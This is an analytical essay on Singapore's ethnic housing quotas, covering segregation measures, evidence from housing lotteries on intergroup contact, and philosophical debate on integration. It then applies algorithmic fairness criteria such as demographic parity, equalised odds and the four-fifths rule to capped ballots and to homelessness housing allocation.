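Singapore's caps don't guarantee a low D either. Suppose ten blocks of 100 flats house 750 Chinese, 150 Malay and 100 Indian/Others households. Six blocks each have 25 Malay, 67 Chinese and 8 Indian/Others households, and the other four each have 87 Chinese, 13 Indian/Others and no Malay households. Every block and the neighbourhood as a whole meet the caps, but D between Malay households and everyone else is 0.47, higher than in the two-block example without a cap. The caps limit a group's share of each block but don't require a minimum, and D also counts the blocks where the group is absent.

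D also depends on the size of the areas used to calculate it. Bhattacharya (2024), in *Intergroup Contact and its Effects on Discriminatory Attitudes*, calculates D for the Indian city of Pune, comparing historically disadvantaged castes and tribes with everyone else. Across the city's wards (electoral districts), it rose from 0.15 in 2001 to 0.20 in 2011. She cites other research showing that Indian cities are more segregated within wards than between them, and a ward-level index can't detect segregation within wards.

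Sundstrom (2020), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of the City*, lists four further dimensions that the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton use alongside dissimilarity: exposure, concentration, centralisation and clustering. Exposure is the closest to everyday contact, because it measures the average share of a household's neighbours who belong to another group. In the two-block example, the cap raises the average Malay household's share of Chinese neighbours from 66 to 75 per cent. Although D falls from 0.40 to 0, the average Chinese household's share of Malay neighbours rises only from 22 to 25 per cent.

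### Two readings of the rise in constrained blocks

Leong takes the rise in constrained blocks, from 24.4 per cent in 1989 to 30.8 per cent in 2025, as a sign that "ethnic gentrification is here to stay", by which he means that groups are still clustering. Buyers' preferred locations support this view. Chinese buyers consistently favour central areas such as Bishan, Ang Mo Kio and Queenstown, while Malay buyers favour Marsiling, Jurong West, Pasir Ris and Tampines. After 36 years of quotas, many households evidently still want to live where their group is already numerous.

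But a cap has an effect only where it binds, so a rising number of blocks at the cap can also mean that the policy is doing more. Suppose a town has 100 blocks of 100 flats each. Ten blocks are 70 per cent Malay and the other 90 are 10 per cent Malay, so 10 per cent of blocks are at or above the 25 per cent cap. Over the years the ten blocks fall to 25 per cent, and the households who would have lived there raise the Malay share in 30 other blocks from 10 to 25 per cent. Now 40 per cent of blocks are at the cap, but the dissimilarity index (D) between Malay households and everyone else has fallen from 0.40 to 0.27, and no block is more than 25 per cent Malay.

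The number of blocks that reach their ethnic caps also depends on the ethnic mix of the population. The Indian/Others share of residents has come close to that group's caps, so more blocks would reach them even if nobody's preferences changed. The size of this effect depends on who lives in HDB flats. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data for Malays granted permanent residency and citizenship* (2026) puts Indians and Others together at 9.4 per cent of citizens, compared with 12.6 per cent of all residents.

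Leong reads the figures for the permanent resident quota the opposite way. The share of blocks at that quota fell from 5.18 per cent in 2017 to 1.56 per cent in 2025, which he considers a good sign for the policy. The fall could equally mean that fewer permanent residents were buying flats. To choose between these readings, researchers would need each group's actual share in every block, from which they could calculate D for each year. HDB's online form shows only whether a sale is allowed, so it gives the same result for a block that is exactly 25 per cent Malay as for one that is 40 per cent Malay.

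### Ethnicity, income and trust in Singapore

Shin Bin Tan (2023), in *Do ethnic integration policies also improve socio-economic integration?*, measured segregation from 1990 to 2020 for the whole country, districts and single buildings. Ethnic and socio-economic segregation were both generally low, but they fluctuated in opposite directions. Public housing was less segregated than private housing by both measures. Because the caps don't apply to private housing, Tan takes this difference as evidence that the policy is broadly effective. This evidence is only suggestive, since private housing also attracts richer buyers and HDB has other restrictions on who may buy its flats, such as income ceilings.

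Among districts made up mostly of public housing, those with more ethnic segregation had less socio-economic segregation on average. Tan suggests that the caps' effect on resale prices may explain this. If the caps raise prices in some blocks and lower them in others, they could sort households by income while mixing them by ethnicity. Her data include property sales, and to the extent that prices are used as a proxy for income, price changes caused by the caps could look like economic segregation even if nobody moved.

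Lim, Leong and Suliman (2019), in *Managing Singapore's residential diversity through Ethnic Integration Policy*, report a similar division from focus groups with 27 HDB estate agents. The agents said buyers care most about price and location, and within those limits also consider the race, nationality and class of a neighbourhood's residents. Lim and colleagues credit the EIP with reducing the separation people would choose, but argue that it does nothing about the separation that prices impose, and that a class divide is emerging as an unintended result. The agents reported what they had heard from buyers, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are.

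A larger survey asked Singaporeans directly about their neighbours, but it asked about immigrants, not ethnic groups. Just under half of the 4,015 respondents said that immigrants should ideally make up no more than 10 per cent of their block (Hussain 2019, *Majority of Singaporeans want 1 in 5 people or fewer*).

The evidence on trust is less encouraging. Leong, Ang and Tambyah (2024), in *Using spatial big data to analyse neighbourhood effects on immigrant inclusion*, combined a survey of 1,188 people with data on resale prices and local amenities. People reported lower trust and quality of life in neighbourhoods with more ethnic minority and immigrant households, even after the researchers accounted for differences between individuals. Residents of neighbourhoods with more immigrants were also more in favour of restricting immigration, though less so near a community club, a government-run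 centre for classes and social events. Leong's 2026 report identifies Jurong West, Marsiling and Woodlands as areas where trust is low and both the minority and permanent resident quotas bind.

A defender of the caps could argue that ethnic concentration lowers trust, and that without the caps there would be more concentration and even less trust. A sceptic could reply that people with more minority neighbours trust others less, when contact is supposed to have the opposite effect. The survey can't show which is right because people weren't assigned to neighbourhoods at random. Those with less money or fewer choices may have ended up in places that lower trust for reasons other than their ethnic mix.

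Leong concludes that the quality of contact matters more than the quantity, and recommends using shared places such as hawker centres and community clubs to encourage it. At a seminar reported in RSIS's *Tracking the Ethnic Integration Policy* (2025), the sociologist Chua Beng Huat questioned the focus on neighbourhoods. He said most Singaporeans spend most of their time at school, at work or elsewhere, so the people who look for community near home are typically homemakers, the elderly and young children. In *Segregation Across Neighborhoods in a Small City*, Lee, Lim and Shen (2022) used phone records to follow people's movements in Singapore and found that daily movements were still segregated by poverty.

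### What happens when neighbours are assigned by lottery

People who choose mixed neighbourhoods may already have been more tolerant. Researchers have avoided this problem by studying housing schemes that assign neighbours by lottery.

After a fire destroyed nearly half of a slum in Hyderabad, India, in 2005, the state built 1,792 flats on the site. The new owners drew their flat numbers from a bucket in public. Disabled and some elderly residents drew first, for the ground floor. Groups of four flats share a corridor, so the draw randomly determined how many of a family's closest neighbours were Hindu and how many were Muslim. For *Near and Dear?*, Barnhardt (2009) surveyed 1,363 households there.

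Hindus with more Muslim neighbours had better opinions of Muslims, by 0.25 to 0.40 standard deviations depending on the measure. Because people may hide their prejudices in a survey, the study also included a computer test of how quickly they link each religion with "good". Bias on this test was 0.20 to 0.57 standard deviations lower among Hindu children with more Muslim neighbours. Muslims' opinions of Hindus did not change significantly, and some measures were slightly worse. Muslims had started with the better opinion of the other group, so the two groups' attitudes moved closer together.

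Bhattacharya studied a similar lottery in Pune, which moved families from 33 slums into two sites. She measured the share of households on each person's floor that belonged to the other of two broad caste groups. With one standard deviation more mixing, trust in people of other castes was 9.6 percentage points higher, and support for a family member marrying outside the caste was 7.2 points higher. Mixing had no effect on support for affirmative action or on how important people considered their own caste.

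People with more neighbours from other castes were also 9.5 points more likely to believe that caste injustice had grown in the past ten years. Bhattacharya counts this as a favourable change in attitudes because it suggests greater awareness of discrimination. A government that measured harmony by how few people complain of injustice would count it as a setback.

Her sample is a weakness. Of the 947 flats, 411 had been illegally sublet, and she could survey only 219 households. The families who stayed may have been more comfortable in mixed buildings than those who left. She finds that the caste mix of a floor didn't affect who took part, which partly addresses this concern.

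Both studies measured contact among four flats on a corridor or the households on one floor, but HDB's caps apply to whole blocks and neighbourhoods. A block of 100 flats could meet the Malay cap with all 25 Malay households on three floors, leaving most Chinese households with no Malay neighbour on their own floor. The Indian families also couldn't choose their neighbours, whereas HDB buyers choose among the blocks and floors open to them. The lotteries show that living side by side can improve attitudes, but they don't measure the effect of a block-level cap.

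They also give little information about the conditions under which contact works. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice if the groups have equal status, share goals, cooperate and have the support of authority or custom. A 2006 review of 515 studies found that contact usually reduces prejudice even without these conditions, though by much less. But Barnhardt notes that only two of those studies were experiments with adults, and neither involved ethnic groups.

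The number and size of the groups may also affect integration. In the 1980s, Indonesia moved two million people from different ethnic groups into hundreds of new communities. *Unity in Diversity?* (Bazzi et al., 2019) compared how these communities later developed. In those with many small groups, more people spoke the national language at home, married across ethnic lines and gave their children names less tied to one group. In those with a few large groups, ethnic attachment grew and integration declined. Both effects were weaker where the groups lived apart within the community.

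A common measure of diversity is the chance that two residents picked at random belong to different groups. It is 0.9 in a community of ten equal groups and 0.5 in a community of two equal groups. For Singapore's three official categories it is about 0.42, because one group makes up nearly three-quarters of the population. A typical HDB block therefore resembles neither kind of Indonesian community, and the study's main lesson for Singapore is that mixing can strengthen ethnic identity as well as weaken it.

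### Anderson, Shelby and Young on whether to integrate

Even if quotas produced contact and trust, a government would still need to justify limiting people's choices to achieve them. Philosophers have debated this mainly in the case of Black Americans, whom the state and private lenders kept out of white neighbourhoods for much of the twentieth century.

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defends integration in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010). According to JSRI, a Jesuit research institute in New Orleans, she argues that segregation causes racial injustice by cutting Black Americans off from economic opportunities, leading to stigma and discrimination, and damaging democracy. Anderson argues that officials and professionals who rarely meet people from another group don't understand that group's problems and don't have to answer to its members. According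 to Krishnamurthy's *Anderson on Democratic Ideals and Racial Integration*, she holds that citizens should interact as equals in all the institutions of civil society, but that such interaction should be voluntary in private life.

Anderson therefore argues that remedies such as investment in segregated schools and neighbourhoods can't achieve racial justice without integration, according to a report of one of her lectures in University Times' *CRSP lecturer*. The philosopher Shrage explains that Anderson doesn't consider a neighbourhood integrated if its racial groups have little contact on equal terms. By that standard, meeting HDB's caps only creates an opportunity for integration.

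Tommie Shelby replies in *Dark Ghettos* (2016) that justice doesn't require poor Black residents to move to white neighbourhoods. Two of his reasons, as Poama (2017) explains in *Staying in or moving out?*, are that the benefits are uncertain and that people who move risk discrimination, harassment and even violence from their new neighbours. Shelby also thinks that the people who have gained most from injustice should bear most of the burden of correcting it, and that integration puts much of this burden on the victims of injustice. He proposes "egalitarian pluralism", which would end housing discrimination and transfer resources to poor Black neighbourhoods, so that residents could stay or leave without losing out.

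Poama objects that Shelby judges integration against a standard of certainty, though its alternatives are uncertain too. He cites Gautreaux, a programme begun in the 1970s that helped Black families leave segregated housing. In a later review, 75 per cent of the children who moved to other neighbourhoods were employed, compared with 41 per cent of those who stayed in the ghetto. Poama adds that integration should come first while public money is scarce, because rebuilding poor neighbourhoods has often failed. Shelby could answer that this scarcity is part of the injustice.

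Madva (2019), in *Integration, Community, and the Medical Model of Social Injustice*, thinks that both Anderson and Shelby are more confident than the research justifies. He leans towards Shelby's pluralism but thinks some deliberate integration is probably necessary. He also finds the evidence weaker for integrating neighbourhoods than for integrating schools and workplaces, which matters for housing quotas.

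The political theorist Iris Marion Young raised a more basic objection. Segregation is wrong, in her view, because it deprives people of resources and opportunities, and living apart is not wrong in itself. Shrage lists her criticisms of integration programmes:

- They disrupt the lives of the excluded group and leave the dominant group almost undisturbed.
- They dismiss people's legitimate wish to live near others with whom they feel an affinity.
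- They tend to meet resistance and fail, and the segregated group then gets the blame.
- They aim at the right proportions of people in each place instead of at material disadvantage.

Young's alternative is "differentiated solidarity". People would be free to cluster for mutual support or to maintain a culture, as long as they didn't exclude others and clustering gave nobody better access to public goods. She also asks each group to be open to "unassimilated otherness", so that people could live and cooperate with others without having to become like them.

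Shrage replies that Young attacks a position that American supporters of residential integration don't hold. They want to give Black families the same choices as white families, and have generally not tried to match every neighbourhood to the population as a whole. She thinks they would accept a mostly Black neighbourhood that people had freely chosen.

That reply doesn't work for the EIP, which does aim to keep each block close to the national mix. Singapore's caps limit the choices of both minority and majority households, and a block can never have a non-Chinese majority unless it already had one in 1989 or some flats are empty. Young's objection to proportions therefore applies more directly to Singapore than to the American programmes she was criticising. Her complaint about disruption applies only partly, since HDB doesn't force any owner to move and also turns away Chinese buyers.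 But minority owners bear most of the losses on resale, which is the kind of unequal burden that worries Shelby.

Young's freedom to cluster depends on groups living apart without rivalry or unequal treatment. The strongest answer to her in Singapore is the government's doubt that this would last. Dhanabalan feared communal agitation in a country that had seen deadly riots 25 years earlier. Tan Ern Ser, a sociologist quoted by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, argues that Singapore is not "a post-racial country" and points to enclaves in cities without such policies. The strength of this answer depends on how likely conflict would be without the caps, and there is no direct evidence of that from Singapore, which has had them since 1989.

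### Whether dispersal weakens minorities

A community that lives close together can support its own places of worship, shops and associations, and can act together in politics. Shelby argues that full integration would scatter Black residents in small numbers among white ones, weakening their institutions and solidarity. Matthew, in *Racial Integration and Devaluation*, argues that Black Americans should reject integration because closer contact with people who value them less, including for their physical features, would lead them to adopt that low opinion of themselves.

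Chua's point about where people spend their time weakens both this argument and the case for the caps in Singapore. If most people find their community at work, at school or at a mosque across town, spreading households over many blocks does less damage to that community, but neighbours from different groups also have less contact with one another. The loss of community would be greatest for the elderly and for parents at home with small children, who depend most on the people nearby.

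Dispersal has a more predictable effect on votes. Suppose a city has four constituencies of 1,000 voters each, and 800 of the 4,000 voters are Malay. If they all live in one constituency, they make up 80 per cent of its voters and can choose its representative. If no constituency may be more than 22 per cent Malay, the limit for HDB neighbourhoods, they must be spread over all four and can't win any of them alone.

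Singapore uses a second quota to ensure that ethnic minorities are represented in Parliament. In its Group Representation Constituencies, voters elect a team of candidates that must include at least one member of an ethnic minority, so Parliament has minority members even if no constituency has a minority majority. Supporters of the housing quotas can also argue that when minority voters live everywhere, every party has a reason to court them, whereas a party that wins one enclave may be ignored elsewhere.

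A member elected mainly by Malay voters would have to satisfy them to keep the seat, while a Malay member of a group constituency's team depends on a mostly Chinese electorate. Eugene Tan, in *Multiracialism Engineered*, examines the housing caps and the group constituencies together and disputes the official view that Singaporeans have internalised multiracialism in their politics.

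## Group fairness metrics applied to a capped ballot

Philosophers who argue about integration judge a quota by the neighbourhoods it produces, while computer scientists usually judge an allocation rule by comparing how often members of each group get what is being allocated. Most of their tests come from research on credit and criminal justice, where an algorithm predicts something about a person and an official acts on the prediction. HDB's ballot makes no predictions, so some of the tests don't apply to it. The results of the others depend on which households an analyst counts.

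### Four criteria and what they were for

Let S = 1 if a household gets a flat and S = 0 if it doesn't. Let G be the household's group, and let Y = 1 if the household qualifies for a flat or needs one. P(S = 1 | G = a) is then the probability that a household from group a gets a flat.

Demographic parity is the criterion that selection rates be equal across groups:

P(S = 1 | G = a) = P(S = 1 | G = b)

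Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that this is a poor test for lending. A bank could pass it by lending to people who will repay in one group and to people who won't in another, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a bank that could foresee every default would fail. They propose equalised odds instead, which requires equal selection rates among people who will repay and also among people who won't:

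P(S = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = P(S = 1 | G = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

Equal opportunity is a weaker version that keeps only the condition for y = 1. A bank meets it if applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group.

Hardt and colleagues tried these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3 per cent of the highest possible profit, but Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white people who would have. Equal opportunity earned 92.8 per cent, equalised odds 80.2 per cent and demographic parity 69.8 per cent.

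Calibration concerns the score behind a decision. If R is a predicted probability, then within every group a share r of the people who score r should turn out to be positive cases:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = r, for every group a and score r

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) discusses this condition in connection with COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely an American defendant is to be arrested again. Critics found that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk than white defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score corresponded to the same probability of rearrest for both groups.

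### One block and 200 applicants

Suppose 200 households apply for 100 flats in a single block: 120 Chinese, 60 Malay and 20 Indian/Others. Without caps, the ballot gives each household a 50 per cent chance of a flat. The Malay cap limits Malay households to 25 flats, leaving 75 for the other 140 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Average flats, no cap | Selection rate, no cap | Average flats, Malay cap binding | Selection rate, Malay cap binding |
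|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 120 | 60 | 50% | 64.3 | 53.6% |
| Malay | 60 | 30 | 50% | 25 | 41.7% |
| Indian/Others | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10.7 | 53.6% |

The table treats the cap as binding in every ballot. It binds in about 11 ballots out of 12, when more than 25 of the first 100 households in the queue are Malay, and including the other ballots lowers the average Malay rate only to 41.5 per cent. The ballot meets demographic parity only without the cap.

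A binding cap also splits the ballot, in effect, into two queues, each with its own stock of flats. In the uncapped ballot, one more Malay applicant slightly lowers everyone's chance, from 100 in 200 to 100 in 201. Under the cap, the extra applicant lowers only the Malay rate, from 25 in 60 to 25 in 61. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, call a system that gives each group a fixed share of the budget "weighted prioritization" and name public housing as one of its uses.

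The same policy can favour minorities. If 180 Chinese households and 20 others apply for the 100 flats, the Chinese cap of 87 gives Chinese applicants a rate of 48.3 per cent, while 13 of the 20 others get a flat, or 65 per cent. Which group loses depends on who applies where. If c is a group's cap as a share of the flats and s is its share of the applicants, the rate for that group divided by the rate for everyone else is

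c/(1 − c) × (1 − s)/s

whenever the cap binds and all the flats fill. The ratio is 1 when s equals c, and it falls as the group's share of applicants rises above the cap. The total number of applicants doesn't affect it.

Each ethnic group's block cap is higher than its share of residents, so the caps breach demographic parity mainly where a group applies in unusually large numbers. The government introduced the caps to limit this kind of clustering.

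### The four-fifths rule

An analyst who finds unequal rates still has to decide how large a difference matters. American regulators have long used a ratio, set out in hiring guidelines from 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). The Justice Department has since concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and the EEOC, the US agency that enforces equal employment law, is close to withdrawing them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Computer scientists have also adopted the four-fifths ratio as a fairness test.

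Both ballots fail it. The Malay rate in the first is 0.78 of the rate for other applicants, and the Chinese rate in the second is 0.74 of the rate for the others. The formula above shows where each cap would fail.

| Group | Block cap | Share of applicants above which the ratio is below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% | 89.3% |
| Malay | 25% | 29.4% |
| Indian/Others | 15% | 18.1% |

Under the EEOC's guidelines, a larger difference may also not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The Malay shortfall in the first ballot meets both conditions. An uncapped ballot would give Malay households 25 flats or fewer about one time in 12, so someone who saw only the result couldn't rule out chance. If ten blocks had the same applicants and the same result, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The guidelines allow for this by letting agencies consider a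 procedure's effects over a longer period.

A regulator needs such tests because an employer may hide a bias or be unaware of it. Singapore's government announced its cap, so nobody has to infer it from the results. But a ratio can't establish the reason for the cap. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this point with two lending scenarios that produce identical statistics on race, score and repayment, even though the best predictor relies directly on race in one and only on wealth in the other. Any test that uses only those statistics must give the same result for both. Similarly, a Malay cap of 25 gives a ratio of 0.78 whether the official who set it wanted mixed blocks or wanted to keep Malay families out. Hardt and colleagues say that neither passing nor failing their own test proves whether a predictor is fair, and they recommend using it to find cases to investigate.

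It also matters whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. With ten times as many applicants for the same 100 flats, the Malay rate is 4.2 per cent and the rate for others 5.4 per cent. The difference shrinks from 12 percentage points to about one, but the ratio is still 0.78. Moon and Guha found the same pattern in shelter data from a large North American city. They modelled a policy of housing families before single adults when only 5 per cent of homeless people could get a home. Refugees, who were more often in families, had a 5.5 per cent chance and non-refugees 4.4 per cent. An official might dismiss a difference of about one point, while a non-refugee could see that refugees had a 26 per cent better chance. Giving families and single adults fixed shares of the homes reduced that advantage to 13 per cent.

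### Applicants, eligible households or everyone

A group's selection rate is the number of flats it receives divided by its number of applicants. Using a different denominator can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the block stands in an area of 1,250 households, of which 170 (13.6%) are Malay, close to the Malay share of residents nationally. Of the 1,250 households, 1,000 are eligible for a new flat, including 160 Malay households.

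| Denominator | Malay households | All other households | Malay rate ÷ other rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 25 of 60 (41.7%) | 75 of 140 (53.6%) | 0.78 |
| Eligible households | 25 of 160 (15.6%) | 75 of 840 (8.9%) | 1.75 |
| All households | 25 of 170 (14.7%) | 75 of 1,080 (6.9%) | 2.12 |

The cap appears to disadvantage Malay applicants, but eligible Malay households are 1.75 times as likely as other eligible households to get a flat in the block, even with the cap in force.

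*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) cites a 2018 report by Los Angeles County's homelessness authority, which found that Black people made up 9 per cent of the county's population but 40 per cent of its homeless population. If the authority gave 400 of every 1,000 homes to Black people, Black homeless people would receive homes at the same rate as other homeless people. Among all residents, however, Black people would receive homes at nearly seven times the rate of everyone else. Few people would call that unfair to residents who already have homes, so the denominator here should be the people who need one.

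The best choice is less obvious for an HDB ballot. Counting applicants makes sense because a household that never wanted the block loses nothing when someone else gets it, but the rules also affect who applies. If 20 of the 60 Malay households expect the cap to shut them out and don't apply, 40 Malay households and 140 others remain. Malay households are then 22 per cent of applicants, the cap seldom binds, and every group's rate is about 55 per cent. The ballot comes close to demographic parity, although Malay households get about 22 flats instead of 25. The EEOC's guidelines partly address this problem by allowing a smaller difference to count as adverse impact if an employer's actions have discouraged a group from applying.

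### Block, estate and repeated attempts

The result also depends on how many stages of the process an analyst includes in one calculation. HDB's ballot gives every group the same distribution of queue numbers, so it meets demographic parity. The inequality arises later, when households choose flats and some find their group's quota full. The EEOC's guidelines start with the "bottom line" of the whole process, and call for examining the separate stages only if the total shows an adverse impact or in special cases such as a history of discrimination.

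Blocks can also be combined. Suppose the two ballots above are for an East block and a West block in one estate, and each household applies for only one block. Suppose also that the West block's 20 non-Chinese applicants are 12 Malay and 8 Indian/Others households.

| | Chinese | Malay | Indian/Others | Lowest rate ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East block | 53.6% | 41.7% | 53.6% | 0.78 |
| West block | 48.3% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0.74 |
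| Whole estate | 50.4% | 45.6% | 56.8% | 0.80 |

Each block fails the four-fifths rule, but the estate as a whole just passes. In a real sale, households apply for an estate and choose among its blocks. If every household in this example would accept either block, Malay applicants would be 18 per cent of the total, below the cap, and every group's success rate would be close to 50 per cent. That calculation counts a household as successful even if the cap moved it to the block it liked less. The earlier two-block example measured this as a loss of welfare.

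A household that fails in one HDB ballot can try again in another. If the odds stayed as they are in the East block, 66 per cent of Malay households and 78 per cent of others would have a flat after two attempts, a ratio of 0.84, and 80 and 90 per cent would after three. The ratio improves because the rate for other households can't rise above 100 per cent. Malay households would still wait longer on average, 2.4 ballots against 1.9, and an analyst who counted only final results would miss this delay.

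### Why a ballot has no error rate

Equalised odds, equal opportunity and calibration all compare a decision or a score with a fact about the person, such as whether a borrower repays. A ballot number doesn't estimate any fact about the household that draws it. Calibration, for example, would require a certain share of the households with a given number to be positive cases, but a ballot has no outcome that would make a household a positive case.

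If an analyst lets Y = 1 mean "eligible for a flat", every applicant HDB admits to the ballot is a positive case. The 100 applicants who don't get a flat are then all false negatives, and there are no false positives. Each group's error rate is 100 per cent minus its selection rate, so equal opportunity becomes the same test as demographic parity.

If Y instead means urgent need, a pure lottery still makes the two tests agree. Need does not affect a household's odds, so needy households have the same chance as others in their group. Hardt and colleagues note that a decision made independently of everything known about a person always satisfies equalised odds. An uncapped lottery therefore passes every test that compares selection rates, and a lottery with a binding cap fails them all by the same ratio. Their objection to demographic parity in lending also does not apply here, because there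 are no unqualified applicants for a careless selector to admit.

HDB's real ballot usually gives first-time buyers and low-income families better odds. Suppose 100 of the 200 applicants have an urgent need and a 70 per cent chance of a flat, while the other 100 have a 30 per cent chance. The urgent cases include 40 of the 60 Malay applicants and 60 of the 140 others. Without a cap, 34 Malay applicants get a flat on average, or 57 per cent, compared with 47 per cent of the others. Demographic parity fails, but equal opportunity holds exactly, since urgent cases have a 70 per cent chance in every group.

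The cap then moves nine flats from Malay households to others. If it reduces allocations to urgent and less urgent Malay cases by the same proportion, 51 per cent of needy Malay applicants get a flat, compared with 80 per cent of other needy applicants. The ratio is 0.65, worse than the 0.78 for all applicants. An analyst who ignored need would understate how much the cap harms a group with many urgent cases.

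### Predicted need and the impossibility result

Error rates and calibration matter again once an agency ranks people by predicted need. In Los Angeles, people who are homeless answer a survey that scores their vulnerability from 0 to 17. Those who score 8 or more have priority for permanent supportive housing, the most intensive kind of help. The score is a prediction, and it can be wrong more often for one group than another.

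Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such a score generally can't satisfy calibration and two balance conditions at once. One balance condition requires positive cases to have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same of negative cases. These conditions extend equalised odds from yes-or-no decisions to scores.

The reason they conflict takes only a little algebra. Take a group of N people, k of whom are positive cases. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to k, because a share r of the people with score r are positive. Let y be the average score of positive cases and x the average score of negative ones. Then

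(N − k)x + ky = k, and so x = (1 − y) × k/(N − k)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If 40 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other are positive, k/(N − k) is 2/3 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Both equations can then hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means every positive case scores 1 and every negative case scores 0. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same proportion of positive cases. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even if the conditions hold only approximately, prediction must be close to perfect or the proportions must be close to equal.

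The theorem doesn't explain why a capped ballot fails demographic parity. If every applicant qualifies, the proportion of positive cases is 100 per cent in every group, and there is nothing to predict. In the ballot, equal selection rates conflict with a mixed block, and a better algorithm for scoring households wouldn't change that.

### How scarcity widens the ratio

Ranking by need also affects selection rates, and Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that more accurate ranking makes them more unequal. In their model each person has a true level of need, Z, and the agency sees a score

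R = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

where ε is random noise and ρ runs from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0 the score is pure noise and the ranking is a lottery. At ρ = 1 it is perfect. If the average need of two groups differs by Δ and only people above a high threshold t receive help, the ratio of the groups' selection rates grows roughly as e to the power tρΔ. Scarcity, which raises t, and accuracy therefore multiply each other's effect.

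Their simulation gives the two groups an average need of 0.8 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1. The model then produces these ratios between the needier group's selection rate and the other's:

| Accuracy of the score | Help for half the people | Help for 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (a lottery) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| ρ = 1 (perfect) | 1.5 | 3.9 |

Moon and colleagues call noise an "unintentional equity buffer" because it leaves people in the lower-ranked group some chance. They tested the pattern by adding noise to risk scores for 583 families in Toronto's child welfare system and for American breast cancer records. In both datasets, the ratio grew with scarcity, and it grew faster when there was less noise.

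Whether this is a trap depends on the fairness criterion. A perfect ranking that helps the neediest 1 per cent makes no errors, so it satisfies equalised odds but breaches demographic parity by a factor of nearly four. In the cancer data, the model predicted higher mortality for Black patients (0.418) than for white patients (0.325), so a more accurate ranking would give Black patients more of the treatment places. Anyone who wants the places to go to those most at risk would welcome that. The finding is more worrying if the score measures need badly, or if a high score leads to something unwelcome, such as an investigation.

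Scarcity can also exclude a group whose need is no lower than another's. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) simulates two groups with the same rate of need, 23 people in every 1,000, and enough places for 1 per cent of the population. The allocation that reaches the most people in need gives every place to one group, presumably because its needy members are easier to identify, yet it reaches only about 1.6 of every 23 people in need. Equal opportunity would send nearly three-quarters of the places to the other group. A compromise known as proportional fairness would split them about equally. The imbalance here comes from differences in how well the algorithm can predict need in each group. A lottery would avoid this imbalance but reach fewer people in need.

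### Equal allocation and equal outcomes in Los Angeles

Even an agency that measured need perfectly would have to choose between equalising the rates at which groups receive homes and equalising how they fare afterwards. The 2018 report on homelessness in Los Angeles found that the system seemed to match Black people to housing at the same rate as white people, but that Black people returned to homelessness more often than any other group. In *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022) work out when both kinds of equality are possible.

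Jo and colleagues separate three stages. A case manager enrols a person for a type of housing, the person may or may not receive it, and the person later does or doesn't return to homelessness. Groups can have equal rates at one stage and unequal rates at the next. Caseworkers reported that some Black clients were recommended for housing but no landlord would accept them. Jo and colleagues therefore propose a separate test, "equalized faithfulness", of whether people in each group receive the housing they were recommended at the same rate.

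Equal allocation and equal outcomes can both hold only if

(τ₂ − τ₁) × p = b₁ − b₂

Here p is the share of each group that receives housing, b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group that would do well without it, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the average amounts by which housing raises those shares. Suppose 60 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2 would escape homelessness unaided. If housing raises everyone's chance by 30 percentage points, the left side is zero and the right side is 0.2. Equal allocation then leaves a 20-point gap however many homes the city has. To close the gap, the city would have to house two-thirds of group 2 and nobody in group 1.

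If housing raises the share of people who escape homelessness by 10 percentage points in group 1 and 50 in group 2, the city can equalise both housing rates and outcomes by housing exactly half of each group, and 65 per cent of each then escape homelessness. If it has homes for only a quarter of each group, equal housing rates leave a 10-point gap in outcomes. Policymakers control neither how people would fare without housing nor how much housing helps them, so Jo and colleagues conclude that the two goals are usually incompatible.

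A common compromise is to treat people with the same vulnerability score alike. Jo and colleagues prove that outcomes will still usually differ between groups, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that in both groups, low-risk people have an 80 per cent chance of escaping homelessness unaided and high-risk people have a 20 per cent chance. Two-thirds of group 1 are low-risk and two-thirds of group 2 are high-risk, so 60 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2 would escape unaided, as before. The city houses every high-risk person, which raises their chance to 50 per cent. Group 1's rate rises to 70 per cent and group 2's to 60 per cent. This halves the gap while treating high-risk people the same in both groups. To close the rest, the city would have to house some people by other criteria.

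Jo and colleagues find that a policy can narrow the gap further if it also considers how much each person would benefit from housing, but homes then no longer go first to the most vulnerable. A policy that also uses group membership can always do at least as well on outcomes as one that uses every other characteristic. It can equalise outcomes completely if there are enough homes and housing helps each worse-off group by at least the size of its initial disadvantage. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that laws usually prohibit using group membership, and that a well-meant policy might still discriminate.

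These proofs assume that housing never makes anyone worse off on average, that outcomes are either good or bad, and that the city can affect them only by choosing who gets a home. If the city could also improve outcomes for Black tenants once they are housed, for instance by giving them more support after they move in, it could reduce the gap without changing who gets a home.

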